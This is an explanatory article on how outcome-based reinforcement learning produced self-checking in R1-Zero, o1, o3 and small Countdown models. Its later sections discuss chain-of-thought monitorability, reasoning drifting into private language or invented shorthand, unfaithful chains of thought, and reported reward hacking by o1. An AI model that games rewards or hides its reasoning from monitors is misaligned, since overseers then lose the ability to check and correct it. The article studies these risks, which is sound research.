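The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a good response has become more likely by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, raising its probability further does not increase the objective, and a similar limit applies to making bad responses less likely. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift from V3-Base but did not stop it.

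GRPO also differs from the older algorithm PPO in ways that matter for long reasoning. PPO usually subtracts the drift penalty from the reward at each token, so longer responses accumulate a larger penalty, which may keep responses short. PPO also uses a second network, the critic, to predict the result from a partial response. DeepSeek argues that this is especially hard for reasoning models, because they may later revise their work and contradict the partial response.

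In a small experiment, DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with both PPO and GRPO. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much each token's credit relies on the critic. At the common default of 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a direct weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, and the rest of the credit comes from the critic's estimates. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at this setting. At $\lambda = 1$, the final reward reaches every token in full, and PPO nearly matched GRPO. This fits the earlier argument about discounting, although DeepSeek measured accuracy and not how often the model checked its work.

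### Accuracy, length and vocabulary

The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. R1-Zero's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each question and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%.

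On MATH, a standard set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, the model soon got 90% to 95% of the problems in the three easiest levels right and stayed there. Most of the later improvement came on harder problems, and accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. A first attempt is most likely to fail on these harder problems, so checking can help most there.

The average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek did not reward length, and it describes the growth as the model learning to use more thinking time. That is plausible, but GRPO itself may be biased towards long responses, and extra text does not always help. In early trials with smaller models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, responses got longer but became repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not meaningfully improve. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32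 billion parameters and up, and concluded that the method depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

To track reflection more directly, DeepSeek asked three experts to think of words that signal it. They settled on ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training.

The responses were also growing, so if DeepSeek counted words per response, a model that wrote five to seven times as much in the same style would produce the same result. Several of the counted words also have everyday uses. A proof can contain "but" without any reconsideration, and "error" is common in discussions of code. The count is decent evidence that the writing changed, but much weaker evidence that the model caught more of its own mistakes.

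The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. Longer responses alone would not produce this pattern, since responses had been growing for thousands of steps before the surge.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known evidence from the run is a single transcript. DeepSeek took it from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, which was working on this problem: if $a > 1$, find the sum of the real solutions of

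$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x.$$

The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and expands, which gives

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0.$$

All of this is correct. After a gap in the printed transcript, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposes to reevaluate the solution step by step, returns to the original equation, and squares both sides as before. The printed excerpt ends as the model considers squaring a second time.

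The problem does contain a trap at about this point. Squaring can introduce false solutions. The equation above has no $x^3$ term, so its four roots add up to zero, and a careless solver might answer 0. But the left side of the original equation is a square root, so $x$ can't be negative, and $a - x^2$ can't be negative either. The equation factors into

$$(x^2 - x - a)(x^2 + x + 1 - a) = 0.$$

The first factor gives no solution that meets both conditions. The second gives exactly one, so the answer is $x = (\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$.

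So there was good reason to pause, but it is unclear whether the model had noticed the risk of false solutions. The visible part of its second attempt repeats the algebra of the first without mentioning them, and the excerpt ends before the answer. The model went back to the beginning of the problem without being prompted, but the excerpt doesn't show whether this helped.

DeepSeek presented the episode as a discovery by the model and an "aha moment" for the researchers too. But one transcript can't establish that the model changed at a particular moment. The word counts are better evidence on that point, though they come with a complication.

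### What happened around step 8,000

DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, just after the model's use of "wait" began to surge. It reports that the higher limit caused both accuracy and response length to jump at that step. It does not separate the new limit's effect on the use of "wait" from the effect of continued training.

Doubling the length limit could have allowed more responses to reach an answer after a failed first attempt. If "wait" tends to come before a second attempt, the reward for writing it would have gone up as soon as the limit did.

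Continued training could also produce a surge by itself. As in the checking example, a rare but useful habit spreads slowly for a long time and then quickly, so it can seem to appear suddenly even when the pressure on it has been constant. The model occasionally used "wait" from step 4,000, so the higher limit cannot explain why it began using the word, though it may explain much of the later surge. A second run that kept the old limit past step 8,200 would help settle the question, but DeepSeek describes no such run.

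### Mixed languages

R1-Zero's chains of thought were often hard to read because they lacked formatting and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two languages of the training questions. The accuracy reward was the same in either language, so it did not discourage switching.

To measure the effect of R1's reward for keeping to the target language, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without that reward. The model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics accuracy about the same, but slightly reduced coding accuracy.

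The small loss in coding might mean that mixing languages helps the model reason, or it might equally be the usual effect of adding a second, competing objective. Either way, the steady decline in readability shows that an outcome reward does little to keep a chain of thought clear to people. DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what human habits of reasoning allow, but does not test this.

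### Why R1 is a weaker test

DeepSeek-R1, the version most people used, was trained in a longer process that also started from V3-Base. DeepSeek first sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred examples that began with understanding the problem, followed by reflection and verification. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of these examples before any reinforcement learning.

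DeepSeek next applied reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and language. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added some 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers and other material, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on all of them. The last round of reinforcement learning kept the accuracy rewards for reasoning problems and used learned models of human preference for general requests. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while the harmlessness model scored the entire response, including the chain of thought.

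When R1 stops to verify a result, it may be imitating examples that DeepSeek selected because they contained verification. DeepSeek says that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering, and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model too much. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", matching the first-person style of its examples.

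Even R1's tendency to write more on harder problems is partly taught. DeepSeek reports that R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1, fewer than 7,000 on simple contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and presents this as something the model learned in order to succeed. But DeepSeek had also prepared short model answers to trivial sums for the fine-tuning data, to keep such responses concise. Those examples do less to explain the difference between easy and hard contest problems, which may well come from the reward.

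*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for both models, which show what the extra stages added.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate on general requests) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

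R1-Zero was already about as good as R1 or better in mathematics and science. The later training stages mostly improved programming and made the model pleasant to use. So the mathematical ability did not depend on curated examples of reflection, and R1-Zero is the model to study to see what an outcome reward can produce by itself.

A model can also learn habits such as checking its work by imitation, without ever being rewarded for them. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the 800,000 samples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The same kind of model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

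### What peer review changed

DeepSeek released its first account in January 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company responded to the referees by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human and adding detail on the training data, methods and safety. It also told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

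The January version's evidence that reflection had emerged was the growth in length and the "aha moment" transcript. It described the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning and a model that develops strategies autonomously. The longer revised version includes the word counts, the failures with smaller models and the warning about R1's style, so its readers can judge the claim about reflection much better.

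One of the referees, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, still thinks that people read too much into the text. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, he argues that high scores on a fixed set of problems can't distinguish reasoning from memory, because the answers may have been in the training data. DeepSeek's partial reply is that R1 solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

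Kambhampati also objects to the training itself. Every token in a correct response earns the reward, including tangents and dead ends, and he finds it strange to believe that a model trained on outcomes alone has learned something about the process. He is right about any single update, but the effects on irrelevant tangents cancel out over many updates. An outcome reward does shape the process, but it favours whatever raises the chance of a right answer, which need not be an accurate record of how the network reached it. Kambhampati doubts that R1-Zero's chain of thought is such a record, even where it clearly helps the model, and neither the word counts nor the transcript can prove him wrong.

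## OpenAI's o1 and o3, which test their own work

R1-Zero could check its work only by writing more text. OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 can also write programs and run them, so they can find errors they would miss by rereading. But OpenAI has published far less than DeepSeek about how it trained its models, so while o1 and o3 are good evidence of what reasoning models do, they are weaker evidence that an outcome reward taught them to do it.

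### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced o1 and described its training in a few sentences. A reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and accuracy rose both with more training and with more time to think about each problem. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", to break hard steps into simpler ones, and to try another approach when the current one fails. DeepSeek later reported much the same behaviour in R1-Zero.

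On the 2024 AIME, the contest DeepSeek also used, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers to each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%. So OpenAI had a model that could judge answers, but it did not say whether it used that model in training.

The announcement doesn't describe the reward, so OpenAI may have scored only final answers, or it may also have used a process reward for individual steps. The announcement also doesn't say which problems OpenAI trained o1 on or whether o1 first imitated worked solutions that contained checks. *o1: a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, concludes that o1 has no separate search program and that training improved its ability to search within its chain of thought. That would make o1 similar to R1-Zero,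 but we still wouldn't know whether OpenAI rewarded only final answers.

OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's chain of thought and hid the original, partly for competitive reasons and partly so that it could one day monitor the original for signs of, say, manipulation. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, and that it therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please users. This rules out some direct scoring of the reasoning, but it doesn't rule out rewarding correct steps in a proof.

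OpenAI also taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, so at least some of o1's reasoning came from deliberate instruction. OpenAI reported some reward hacking in its safety tests and put the details in a separate system card.

A later statement comes closer to describing an outcome reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that training effectively searches for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward final answer. But this describes reasoning models in general and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained o1.

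### Choosing programs by a hand-designed procedure

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a method of checking programs that engineers designed with one that a model developed in training. The main test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It has six problems, each divided into separately scored subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

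OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, in the International Olympiad in Informatics. The model could run its own C++ programs as it reasoned, but OpenAI used a fixed procedure to choose which of them to submit.

For each subtask, the procedure sampled 10,000 candidate programs. It then prompted the model to write generators, which produce random test inputs, and validators, which check that an input obeys the subtask's rules. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. The procedure ran every candidate on 256 valid inputs and grouped the candidates whose outputs matched on every input. Grouping is useful because correct programs usually agree, while wrong ones can fail in many different ways.

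The procedure then ranked the groups by combining a learned estimate of each program's quality with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and the contest's public examples. Each submission from a group lowered that group's rank, so the system did not use all its attempts on one idea. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years. The system submitted programs for the hardest subtask first. Once it had solved a subtask, it could discard candidates for any broader subtask if they disagreed with that solution.

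With these methods, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 programs at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi could write enough correct programs for a gold medal, but it did not reliably select them when limited to 50 submissions per problem.

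### How o3 checked its own programs

OpenAI tested o3 on the same six problems after the contest. For each one, it gave the model the whole problem, sampled 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. OpenAI was still selecting among programs, but its rule was very simple and used no generated tests, groups or learned scores.

| System | How OpenAI chose the submissions | Submissions per problem | IOI 2024 score |
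|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-designed procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection procedure | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation used | 50 | 395.64 |

The pattern was similar in simulated Codeforces contests, where o1-ioi was rated 1807 by itself, 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full procedure. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without the procedure, 510 points above o1-ioi's best rating. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of that size means winning about 95% of the time.

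OpenAI attributes part of this success to a strategy it found in o3's chains of thought. When a solution is hard to verify, o3 often writes a brute-force program, which tries every possibility and is therefore slow but easy to get right. It then runs this program and its faster solution on the same small inputs and compares the outputs.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* includes one such test. The problem is to find the item at a given position in a list built from a string of letters. The test makes ten random strings of one to four letters, computes the whole list for each by brute force, and looks up three positions in each list. If the fast program gives a different item for any of the 30 lookups, the test prints the mismatch and stops. The fast program passes in the paper's example.

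The code makes the purpose of o3's check clear, whereas R1-Zero's "aha moment" left it unclear whether the model had noticed anything wrong. The result comes from running the programs, so it can contradict what the model expected. Passing on strings of up to four letters doesn't guarantee that the program works on longer ones. Because the test passed, this example shows o3 checking its work but not correcting it.

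The brute-force program would usually fail as an answer because it is too slow to handle large inputs within a contest's time limit, though at the IOI it might earn a few points on subtasks with small inputs. It is useful because o3 then compares its outputs with those of the fast program and fixes the fast program if they differ.

The arithmetic from the checking example shows what this means for training. Suppose the fast program is right half the time. A comparison exposes 90% of the wrong programs and never rejects a right one, and a second attempt is again right half the time. A model that compares and repairs then succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 72.5%. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes the brute-force program, and $c$ the probability that it then goes on to compare and repair. The expected score is

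$$J = 0.5 + 0.225\,pc.$$

The benefit of raising either $p$ or $c$ is proportional to the other. If the model never made the comparison, training would not favour the brute-force program. If $p$ and $c$ both started at 1%, the full strategy would appear in one response in 10,000, so training would rarely reward it.

OpenAI says that the strategy "emerged naturally from end-to-end RL". That may be true, but o3 probably didn't have to invent it. Human contestants commonly test a fast program against a slow one and write about doing so online, so the base model may well have started with usable values of $p$ and $c$. Training could also have built the strategy up from a simpler habit. OpenAI had already trained o1 to run its code against the sample tests in a problem, and a brute-force program provides more tests.

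How much writing brute-force tests contributed to o3's scores is unknown. OpenAI trained o3 considerably more than o1-ioi, and the version it used for the IOI had more recent training data, though that data ended before the contest. OpenAI does not report how often o3 wrote these tests or how it scored without them.

o3 is a clearer case than R1-Zero on the question of myopia. If training had credited each program only with its own score, o3 would have learned to stop writing brute-force programs, so the training was not myopic within a response. It is harder to say whether o3 considers the later comparison when it starts writing the slow program. It uses the strategy selectively, on problems that are hard to verify, which could reflect either planning or a habit triggered by certain kinds of problem. One test would be to tell o3 that it won't be able to run code later and see whether it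 still writes the slow program, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

OpenAI's models were reasoning for far longer by October 2026. That month, the company released 722 manuscripts on open mathematics problems, and *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI has not disclosed how it rewarded the internal model that wrote the manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the reasoning for only ten results.

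### Demski's criticism and the replies

Some safety researchers saw o1 as a step in the wrong direction. In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), Abram Demski argues that this kind of training makes language models harder to understand and brings back the older danger of a system that optimizes hard for a slightly wrong goal.

Demski's argument about understanding starts from GPT-4. If a user asks GPT-4 to reason step by step, the written steps are, in a weak sense, how it reaches its answer. Nobody has trained it to write itself prompts that improve the result in hidden ways, so if the chain of thought helps, it probably helps because of what the words mean. Outcome training removes this assurance because it rewards any pattern that leads to better answers, which could be sounder reasoning or a turn of phrase that happens to put the network in a useful state. He writes that o1 could, in principle,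 learn a new internal language.

The policy-gradient formula bears him out, since nothing in it refers to what a token means to a human reader.

By imitating people, GPT-4 absorbed ordinary human ideas of what a request means, without extra work by its developers. If someone asks it for a plan to manufacture paperclips, it will not propose converting the solar system into paperclips. Demski thinks these ideas are good enough for much useful work but would fail under strong optimization, just as image classifiers fail on pictures altered to fool them. He regards imitating people as a relatively safe training target and wants the industry to stay close to it.

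This second worry seems weaker for mathematics, because the checker measures almost exactly what the developers want. It is more serious for tasks such as research or business, where any score is a rough substitute for the real aim.

A commenter replied that models which reason out loud may be safer than the alternatives, provided that their reasoning stays faithful, meaning that it reflects how they really reach their answers. Another commenter ranked four kinds of system:

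1. Models with light training on human feedback, which people build into larger systems with ordinary programming.
2. Models with long chains of thought, trained with techniques to keep the reasoning faithful, such as having a second model paraphrase it.
3. The same models without those techniques, whose reasoning drifts into a specialized language.
4. Models that reason in internal numerical states and write nothing down.

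He expected each to be less safe and more capable than the one before, and predicted that companies would move steadily down the list. He thought faithful reasoning would let developers see when their methods had failed and improve them, though it would not make a model share their values. He wanted this work done before companies moved on.

Another commenter doubted that o1 was a step towards dangerous optimization. He argued that systems trained on sparse feedback will almost certainly be uncompetitive until well after AI has automated all alignment research, so until then the leading systems will learn from dense rewards. Models trained this way would have local goals tied to their tasks, and while they might seek resources in a limited way, they would not seek power over people in general unless the training rewarded it. He pointed out that chess programs have been superhuman for years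 without causing trouble outside chess.

The commenter and Demski meant different things by "sparse". The commenter meant a system that gets no feedback for a year or more. Demski meant rewards like those in chess, where only winning counts, as opposed to human ratings of each response, and he thought o1 was moving towards such rewards. His examples were rewards for complete formal proofs, for winning text-based games, and for correctly predicting what a program will output. The reply in the thread to the point that chess programs are harmless was that chess is a small closed world, whereas language models deal with the real one, so skill at getting results there could matter much more.

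o1's training probably rewards results within an episode. An episode is long enough to teach a model to write a test now for a comparison later, but far too short to reward a plan that takes a year. The commenter's point about local goals is therefore reasonable for systems like o1. It becomes weaker as developers lengthen episodes, and it does not address goals that arise as a by-product of training.

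One reader in the thread thought OpenAI had probably used process rewards for o1, and hoped that a judge that rewarded correct, relevant and understandable steps would keep the reasoning honest. Another guessed that OpenAI had rewarded only outcomes, and a further reply suggested a mixture, on the grounds that o1's published reasoning was too odd to be plain imitation of experts. Demski agreed that process rewards could help, but not if they merely favoured text that looked readable, because a judge can miss patterns that carry a second meaning. He preferred to penalize a model whose answer changes when someone paraphrases its reasoning. This works only if the paraphrases vary enough to break up the hidden patterns.

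Other readers expected models to keep reasoning mostly in ordinary language. One argued that a backtracking model relies heavily on what it learned from human text to choose its next move, so it cannot easily discard the language of that text. The same reader thought that a model might invent better notation for mathematics, but that automatic proof checking would keep the notation intelligible. Someone replied that few people would call Shinichi Mochizuki's supposed proof of the abc conjecture intelligible, even though it is also written in something like mathematical English.

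### Has the reasoning become harder to read?

Some drift in language is well documented. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* lists words that o3 uses oddly in its reasoning, such as "marinade", "vantage" and "watchers". The same paper found that when reinforcement learning had made a model's reasoning odd, the chain of thought usually still contained a small amount of readable reasoning that was enough to solve the problem. This suggests that the strange text did not encode the reasoning that solved it.

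OpenAI measured monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the model writes. It built 13 evaluations and ran them at different stages of two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor, and monitors given the chain of thought did far better than those given only actions and answers.

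This is evidence against the stronger version of Demski's fear, at least for 2025 models. But a monitor can spot cheating without being able to follow the argument, so the result is weaker evidence that people can still read the reasoning. OpenAI also warns that it has only two runs to go on and that much larger runs could turn out differently. It names several ways training might damage the chain of thought even if no one scores it. Length limits, for example, reward models for writing down less of their reasoning, and random noise in the updates could shift the language.

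OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some of its models during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably had little effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* broadly supports that conclusion, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused about deploying those models.

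In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran a small controlled comparison, training two copies of a four-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. One copy learned with ordinary GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The other wrote each training response jointly with a frozen copy of the original model, called the junior. Each new word came from one of the two, chosen at random with equal odds, and the reward depended on their joint answer. If the trained model drifted into private language, the junior would presumably have trouble continuing the text, and the reward would fall.

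Both copies became about equally good at mathematics on their own. The researchers then made each one alternate with the junior, one reasoning step at a time. The copy from ordinary GRPO kept 94.3% of its solo pass@4 score, and the copy from joint training kept 99.8%. So ordinary outcome training made the reasoning only slightly harder for the original model to continue.

The junior's predictions support the same conclusion. It gave the next token in the GRPO copy's reasoning a typical probability of about 88%, against 89% for the jointly trained copy, and the two didn't differ on AIME problems. These are small effects in a small model, and people can't always follow text that a base model can predict. But the jointly trained copy was no less accurate, so better reasoning on these problems didn't require the drift.

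In larger models, it may be. Jiao and colleagues cite analyses that attribute part of the gain from reinforcement learning to the tokens where a trained model differs most from its base model. They also cite an ARC Prize Foundation report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, plans its moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games using an algebraic shorthand it invented. This is close to what Demski predicted, although people can often learn to read a shorthand.

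Researchers disagree about whether outcome training by default produces reasoning that departs from ordinary English. Some argue that such reasoning can't be necessary for o3's performance, because other developers' models have matched o3 while reasoning in ordinary English. Others suspect that those developers put pressure on the chain of thought, intentionally or not. If so, their models provide little evidence about what an outcome reward does alone. A readable chain of thought may also fail to explain the model's answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that an outcome reward alone does not ensure that a reader could derive the answer from the written steps.

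## The Countdown experiments on why one model learned to backtrack and another did not

The reports on R1-Zero and o3 don't establish how much each model's habits came from its base model. To find out, researchers have to give different base models the same training, which is affordable with small models and simple tasks. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same training on a number puzzle called Countdown to two base models of about three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Only Qwen learned to search for solutions in writing.

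### The puzzle

Countdown is the numbers round of a television game show. In the British version, contestants get six numbers and combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, as Alliot (2015) explains in *(The Final) Countdown*. Researchers usually give language models three or four numbers and ask them to use each one exactly once.

With four numbers, a player first chooses one of 6 pairs and one of 4 operations, which gives 24 options. The next step has 12 options and the last has 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 ways to play. The puzzle takes some searching but very little mathematical knowledge, and a program can check an answer instantly.

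Gandhi and colleagues looked for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which means starting from the target and working back towards the given numbers. A model could use all four to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

| What the model writes | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 30 + 25 = 55, 55 − 3 = 52, 52 − 4 = 48. | Plain calculation |
| 48 is not 32. | Verification |
| That is too high, so start again. | Backtracking |
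| 32 is 8 × 4, so the last step could be to multiply by 4. | Backward chaining |
| Then the first job is to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Subgoal setting |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 × 3 = 15. | Plain calculation |
| 15 is not 8. | Verification |
| Go back to the 5. | Backtracking |
| 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. | Plain calculation |
| That matches the target. | Verification |

The solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Backward chaining and subgoal setting overlap here, because working back from 32 produces the goal of making 8.

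### Same training, different results

Gandhi and colleagues trained both models with PPO for 250 steps. Each model wrote four responses to every puzzle, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1, so the four behaviours earned no points themselves.

Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen began to improve quickly around step 30, when its responses became much longer, and its score rose as it verified and backtracked more. Llama rarely showed any of the four behaviours throughout training. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) repeated the Qwen run with a similar reward, and accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps.

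The two models already differed before training. On Countdown, the Qwen base model used all four behaviours much more often than Llama-3.2-3B did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times Qwen's size. The larger Llama used them more than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

This is expected, since a reward can't strengthen a behaviour that never appears in the sampled responses. But Qwen and Llama had also learned from different text, and Qwen might have been better at arithmetic. To test their explanation, Gandhi and colleagues had to change Llama's behaviour and keep the rest of the training the same.

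### How a language model counted the behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to count four behaviours in each chain of thought, with one question per behaviour. Each question included examples, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification. The model then output the number of distinct instances it found.

Kim and colleagues gave the same questions to a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared its counts with a human rater's on 80 chains of thought. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.98 for verification and 0.92 for backtracking, but only 0.56 for subgoal setting and 0.58 for backward chaining. The last two scores may be lower partly because those behaviors overlap. Findings about verification and backtracking are therefore more trustworthy than findings about the other two.

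Like DeepSeek's word counts, these counts can rise just because responses get longer. In Countdown, after every failed attempt, the model can write again that the result is not the target.

The method also misses checks that a model doesn't put into words. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another until it reached the right one. It must still have been comparing its results with the target in some way, but there were no written checks for GPT-4o-mini to count. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, located part of such a mechanism in a Countdown model trained with DeepSeek's recipe. Switching off as few as three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, could disable the model's self-verification.

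### Priming Llama with examples

Gandhi and colleagues changed how Llama solved puzzles by priming it, which meant briefly fine-tuning it on worked examples before reinforcement learning. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 puzzles in five styles. One style used all four behaviours. The others used backtracking alone or backtracking with one of the other three, and for these they told Claude not to use any other behaviours. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen each on 1,000 examples of a given style.

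After priming, Llama improved about as much under reinforcement learning as Qwen had, and sometimes more. Qwen also benefited from priming.

One control used examples with an empty chain of thought. The other filled the chain of thought with placeholder tokens, to the same length as in the examples with all four behaviours. With either control, Llama ended at about 30% to 35%, roughly where it had ended without priming. The empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it already had.

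So extra length did not help by itself. But placeholder tokens contain no arithmetic, so this control can't separate the benefit of backtracking from the benefit of writing down any working at all. Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by priming Llama-3.2-3B with correct solutions to the same problems, written either as a conversation between several voices or as a monologue. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the model primed with conversations reached 40%, and the one primed with monologues reached about 18%. Kim and colleagues credit the conversational structure, but voices that disagree probably also correct one another more, so the result is compatible with the backtracking explanation.

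All five of Claude's styles included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification or subgoal setting would have been enough without it.

#### Wrong solutions worked as well

Claude often failed to solve the puzzles. Gandhi and colleagues collected examples in which Claude used all four behaviours but reached a wrong answer, and primed Llama with only those. Llama then did as well as it had when primed with correct examples.

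This makes sense because the examples only had to get Llama to try something, check the result and try something else if it failed. Reinforcement learning could then train it to use that behavior to reach correct answers.

The reasoning still has to be about the given puzzle. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, also found that wrong solutions were useful for priming on most tasks. But when they shuffled their examples so that each puzzle came with the solution to a different one, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing. One of the resulting models wrote "Wait", wrote that its result was wrong, went back to an earlier step, and then wrote that 933 matched the problem. Its final answer used 36 twice and came to −1,377. A language model counting behaviours could easily record a verification and a backtrack here, though neither helped solve the puzzle.

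#### What training kept and what it dropped

When Llama started with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. The weakened behaviours persisted when Llama had learned them alongside only backtracking. Training seems to have favoured the most useful of the behaviours Llama started with, and trial and error may be enough to solve a puzzle with four numbers.

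Subgoal setting and backward chaining are forms of planning, because the model decides on a later step before taking an earlier one. Verification and backtracking respond to a result the model has already written, so they don't require it to anticipate anything. In this experiment, then, an outcome-only reward made the model better at correcting itself while it planned less in writing.

### Changing the pretraining text

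Priming used Countdown puzzles, so it might have taught Llama behaviors that only work in that game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried to produce the same behaviors with general mathematical text. They used a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even in these documents.

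They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that showed the four behaviours and the other from documents that showed almost none. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer, so both sets had the same format. They trained Llama on one set or the other by next-token prediction, then put it through the usual reinforcement learning on Countdown.

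The Llama that had read the behaviour-rich text matched Qwen. The other Llama improved little and behaved much like the original. This is good evidence that the habits can come from text about other problems, but weaker evidence that ordinary web text would supply them, because Gandhi and colleagues told the rewriting model to include the behaviours in the behaviour-rich documents.

### How much backtracking to teach

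Gandhi and colleagues compared training with and without examples of backtracking, while Cai and colleagues varied the amount. They used a solver to generate example solutions with a fixed number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the solution took a wrong branch, returned to the last sound decision and continued. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned models, which developers have already trained to follow requests, on these examples. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and format. The Countdown puzzles had four to six numbers. The table gives the models' accuracy after training.

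| Puzzle | Backtracks per example | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
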